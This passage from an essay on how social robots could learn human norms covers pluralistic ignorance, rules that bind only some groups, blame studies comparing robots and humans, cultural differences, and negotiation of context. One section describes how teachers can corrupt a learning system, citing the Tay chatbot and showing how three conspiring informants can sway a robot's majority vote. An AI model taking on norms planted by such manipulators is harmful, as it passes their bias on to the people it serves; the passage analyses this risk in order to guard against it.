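Malle and colleagues note that people can also be wrong about how widespread a norm is in their own community. They cite work by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller on pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that the others accept it.

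Suppose 16 of 20 nurses would like the robot to remind doctors to disinfect their hands, but each thinks the others would find this rude. So nobody reminds a doctor, and a new nurse who does gets disapproving looks. A robot that watches them will infer that reminding doctors is prohibited. A robot that asks what one is "supposed to do" there, as the picture experiments did, will probably infer the same, because people can take the question to be about what others expect. To learn that 80% support the reminders, the robot would have to ask each nurse what she herself would want.

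The prohibition is still a norm under the definition, since the nurses comply with it and demand compliance of one another. A robot that learned it would have learned correctly, but would also help to sustain it. The robot would do better to collect both kinds of answer and tell the nurses when the answers differ.

### Rules for everyone and rules for some

The community that upholds a norm may be much larger than the group that has to follow it. For example, everyone in a shop expects that only cashiers take money from the register. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, call a norm parochial if it applies only to some groups, and point out that most rules of behaviour do not apply to everyone. Yet people seldom say who is exempt. A parent, for example, tells a child "Don't!" without saying who else is allowed to do it.

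Some psychologists think learners fill this gap through an automatic group bias. On this view, learners who see a group regularly do something assume that its members ought to do it, and that the rule applies only to them. Partington and colleagues propose that people instead make a statistical inference based on the "size principle". If a rule covers everyone, its violators should come from all groups, so when they all come from one small group, it becomes more likely that the rule covers only that group.

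To test this, they showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants of two invented kinds, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video pointed out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and said of each, "This is against the rule." Participants then judged whether others with ribbons were breaking the rule too.

Suppose the violators' group has 20 members, seven of whom wear ribbons, and 28 people outside it also wear them. A violator picked at random is one of seven people if the rule covers only that group, and one of 35 if it covers everybody. Each example is therefore five times as likely under the narrow rule, and four examples are 5⁴ = 625 times as likely. The third column of the table applies this calculation to a learner who at first considers both rules equally probable.

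| Violators' group as share of the island | Odds for the narrow rule | Probability for this learner | Responses that limited the rule to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 99.8% | 54% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 94% | 45% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 71% | 43% |

Group bias alone cannot explain the trend in the last column, because ribbons were equally common in both groups. But the evidence influenced people much less than it should have according to the calculation. Partington and colleagues found a similar gap with their own Bayesian model and suggest that people may favour inclusive rules. Participants may also have doubted that the experimenters picked the four examples at random, in which case the calculation overstates the evidence. In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds also used the size of the group, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to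 everyone.

A robot could easily run this calculation if it had the right inputs. It has to know which groups might matter. An earlier paper on the experiment with adults, *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, stresses that people rely on prior knowledge of social categories as well as on statistics. The robot also has to notice who does the same thing without anyone objecting. Suppose staff tell four people not to use a certain lift, and all four are visitors. If visitors make up a fifth of the lift's passengers, this is strong evidence for a rule about visitors. If they make up nine tenths, the evidence favours such a rule by only about 1.5 to 1. If the robot uses the lift only during visiting hours, its own count of passengers will mislead it.

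The safer guess about whom a norm covers depends on whether the norm is a prohibition or a permission. A robot that wrongly assumes a prohibition binds everyone, itself included, will be needlessly cautious, but one that wrongly assumes a permission covers everyone may let a visitor open the medicine cabinet.

### Whether robots face the same norms as people

The robot is neither a nurse nor a visitor, so it also needs to know whether their norms apply to it. Most of the evidence concerns life-and-death decisions. In 2015 Malle, Scheutz and three colleagues published two online experiments with 316 Americans about a coal mine dilemma. A train carrying four miners is about to crash. A repairman, or in another version a repair robot, can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. The researchers reported that participants more strongly expected the robot than the man to divert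 the train, and blamed the robot more if it did not.

The claim about expectations has not held up well. Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed data from 127 of these participants and found that 73.5% had judged it permissible for the robot to divert the train, compared with 65.4% for the man, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also mention later American replications, unpublished at the time, in which the norms for people and robots were indistinguishable.

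The claim about blame has held up better. In 2016 the group repeated the experiment with drawings of the agent. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found that people blamed a human more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed a mechanical-looking robot slightly more for doing nothing. Komatsu and colleagues tested participants in Japan and then in both countries. In all these studies, participants marked blame on a slider from "none" to "the most possible".

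| Experiment | Human: acts | Human: does nothing | Robot: acts | Robot: does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, both countries | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In every row, acting rather than doing nothing adds more to the human's blame than to the robot's. In the first two rows, this is mainly because people blamed the robot less than the human for acting, and in the last two, because they blamed it more for doing nothing.

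The table leaves out the second experiment of 2016, in which Malle and Scheutz openly reported no reliable difference among 941 people. In the first experiment, the effect also disappeared when the text described directing the train "toward the single miner". In the third, the reported p-value for a version without pictures is 0.031, which matches a one-sided test. The usual two-sided value is about 0.06. Komatsu and colleagues cite a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans in which the average effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

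Other groups have found different patterns. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes a 2023 experiment in which people blamed an AI more than a human for acting in the trolley dilemma, the thought experiment behind the mine story. The agent was an AI rather than a robot, which may matter because the 2016 study found different patterns of blame for the "AI" and the mechanical robot.

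The robot's appearance may matter too. Malle and Scheutz found that people blamed a human-looking robot much as they blamed a human, though the difference between the human-looking and mechanical robots was not statistically significant. Laakasuo's *Moral Uncanny Valley* (2021) compared identical choices by humans and by robots of varying uncanniness. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, people judged the choices of humanoid robots less ethical than the same choices by a human or a traditional-looking robot.

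People care about whom a robot saves as well as how many. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in all, on rescues in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it saved one innocent victim than when it saved two people who had caused the accident.

Komatsu and colleagues distinguish norm judgments, made in advance about what an agent should or may do, from blame judgments, made afterwards, which also take the agent's reasons into account. People can easily imagine why a man might be unable to send a train towards someone, but they may find this harder to imagine with a robot. If so, they can hold the robot to the same norm as the man and still blame it more. A robot that judged how strong a norm is by how angry people got would then make mistakes. When it failed to help, people would scold it more sharply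 than they would a nurse, and it could conclude that the duty to help is stronger than the nurses think it is.

In the 2016 experiments, between 23% and 35.5% of participants rejected the premise that a robot can be blamed at all. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, concluded from nine studies that people do not want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war. That would amount to a norm that robots, unlike nurses, should leave certain decisions to a person.

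In the experiments with pictures of a library and a beach, participants said what people should do there, so a starting norm base built from their answers assumes that the robot has the same duties as people. For norms about quiet, queueing and knocking, designers can avoid this assumption by asking people about the robot directly, as researchers did when they collected ratings of robots in living rooms.

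### Robots in different cultures

Komatsu and colleagues predicted that culture would affect norm judgments more than blame, because norms express a community's traditions, while blame depends more on how people everywhere reason about causes and intentions. Their second experiment, with 712 Japanese and 422 American participants, used a harsher dilemma in which the agent can stop the train only by dropping a miner onto the tracks. Among Japanese participants, 50.6% found this permissible for a robot and 39.7% for a human, compared with 54.8% and 56.8% among Americans. Both groups blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, though the difference was not significant in the American sample alone.

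The Japanese participants in this experiment were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37. Age or education could therefore explain part of the gap between the countries. However, an older Japanese sample in the first experiment was also about ten points more permissive of the robot than of the human.

Designers of household robots need to know about much smaller matters, such as whether a robot may enter a bedroom or correct a grandparent in front of guests. Cross-cultural evidence about such norms seems to be lacking. Komatsu and colleagues list earlier comparisons between countries, including the United States, Japan, Korea, China, Mexico and Germany, but these examined general attitudes towards robots or assumptions about what they are like. Favourable attitudes do not show which rules people want a robot to follow. In Komatsu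 and colleagues' own data, the Japanese participants trusted the robot more and credited it with more mental capacities, but neither difference predicted the cultural differences in the norms.

### Teachers who mislead

A robot that learns from the people around it will meet some who teach it badly, by mistake or on purpose. Malle and colleagues mention Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages within a day, and Chappie, a film robot that grows up among criminals. They reply that children face the same problem, and that "we must trust human communities" to make up for the failings of some teachers. They add that people must also find ways to correct an individual robot's mistakes.

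A robot can learn norms more reliably from many people than from one, as long as their mistakes are independent. Suppose nine people tell the robot whether a norm holds, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority will be right 98% of the time. But if three of the nine conspire to mislead the robot, the majority is right only when at least five of the other six are, which happens 66% of the time.

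Conspiracy is only part of the problem, because a robot hears more from some people than from others. Presumably only a tiny minority of Twitter's users made the effort to teach Tay to be racist. On a ward, the robot may learn most from a bored patient who talks to it all afternoon. The comparison with children is also limited, because a child usually has a few adults who look after it for years and notice when it picks up something ugly. A robot can change a stored number in a second, and its manufacturer may copy the change to every other robot of the same model.

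Communities can be wrong as a whole, too. The 2019 paper opens with the remark that many past communities have died out with "suboptimal systems of norms". If staff on a ward habitually take some patients' complaints of pain less seriously than others', most of the robot's teachers will pass the habit on, and the majority it relies on for correction will be the source of the error.

The starting norms that Malle and colleagues recommend reduce this risk only if some of them resist updating. Olson's test with reversed teachings showed that fixed principles protect prohibitions far better than obligations. The robot could also require more evidence for riskier changes. It might adopt a new courtesy on one person's word but relax a strong prohibition only after several people in different roles agree. Somebody would still have to decide whose agreement counts, and patients could easily end up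 with no say.

### Negotiating the context

People on a ward who agree on its norms must still agree on when they apply. According to the philosophical idea of the "extended mind", thinking can reach beyond the head, for instance into a notebook that a forgetful person relies on. In *Extended Norms*, Arnold and Scheutz (2022) apply this idea to norms, arguing that norms depend partly on outside cues and on what people and machines do together. They would keep explicit norms, but they argue that those involved may have to negotiate what counts as a normative context and what falls under a norm. If so, norms inside the machine would not be enough to make its decisions accountable.

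Suppose Ms. Jones' daughter is a doctor and looks under her mother's bandage during a visit. The robot has one norm to wait outside during examinations and another to announce itself during visits. When it stops at the door, the daughter says, "Come in, I'm only visiting." A passing nurse says, "Wait, that wound is open." The robot's stored norms don't determine who is right, and perhaps there was no right answer until the robot stopped and the two women responded.

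If the robot enters and the wound becomes infected, a log of its norms will show that it correctly followed the rule for visits, but the decisive step was the daughter's remark in the doorway. To find out who was responsible, the hospital would also need to know who said what, who had the authority to say it, and whether the robot had reason to doubt it.

The robot can store the remark as more evidence about the context when there is a fact to discover, such as whether the wound is open. This works less well when people are still deciding what they are doing, because the robot's question may then influence their answer, much as a clarifying question can suggest that the robot will obey.

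Negotiation also favours people who are present, awake and confident, and Ms. Jones may be none of these. A hospital could let people at the bedside decide whether a visit has become an examination, but they should not be able to negotiate the rule that a doctor must approve morphine.
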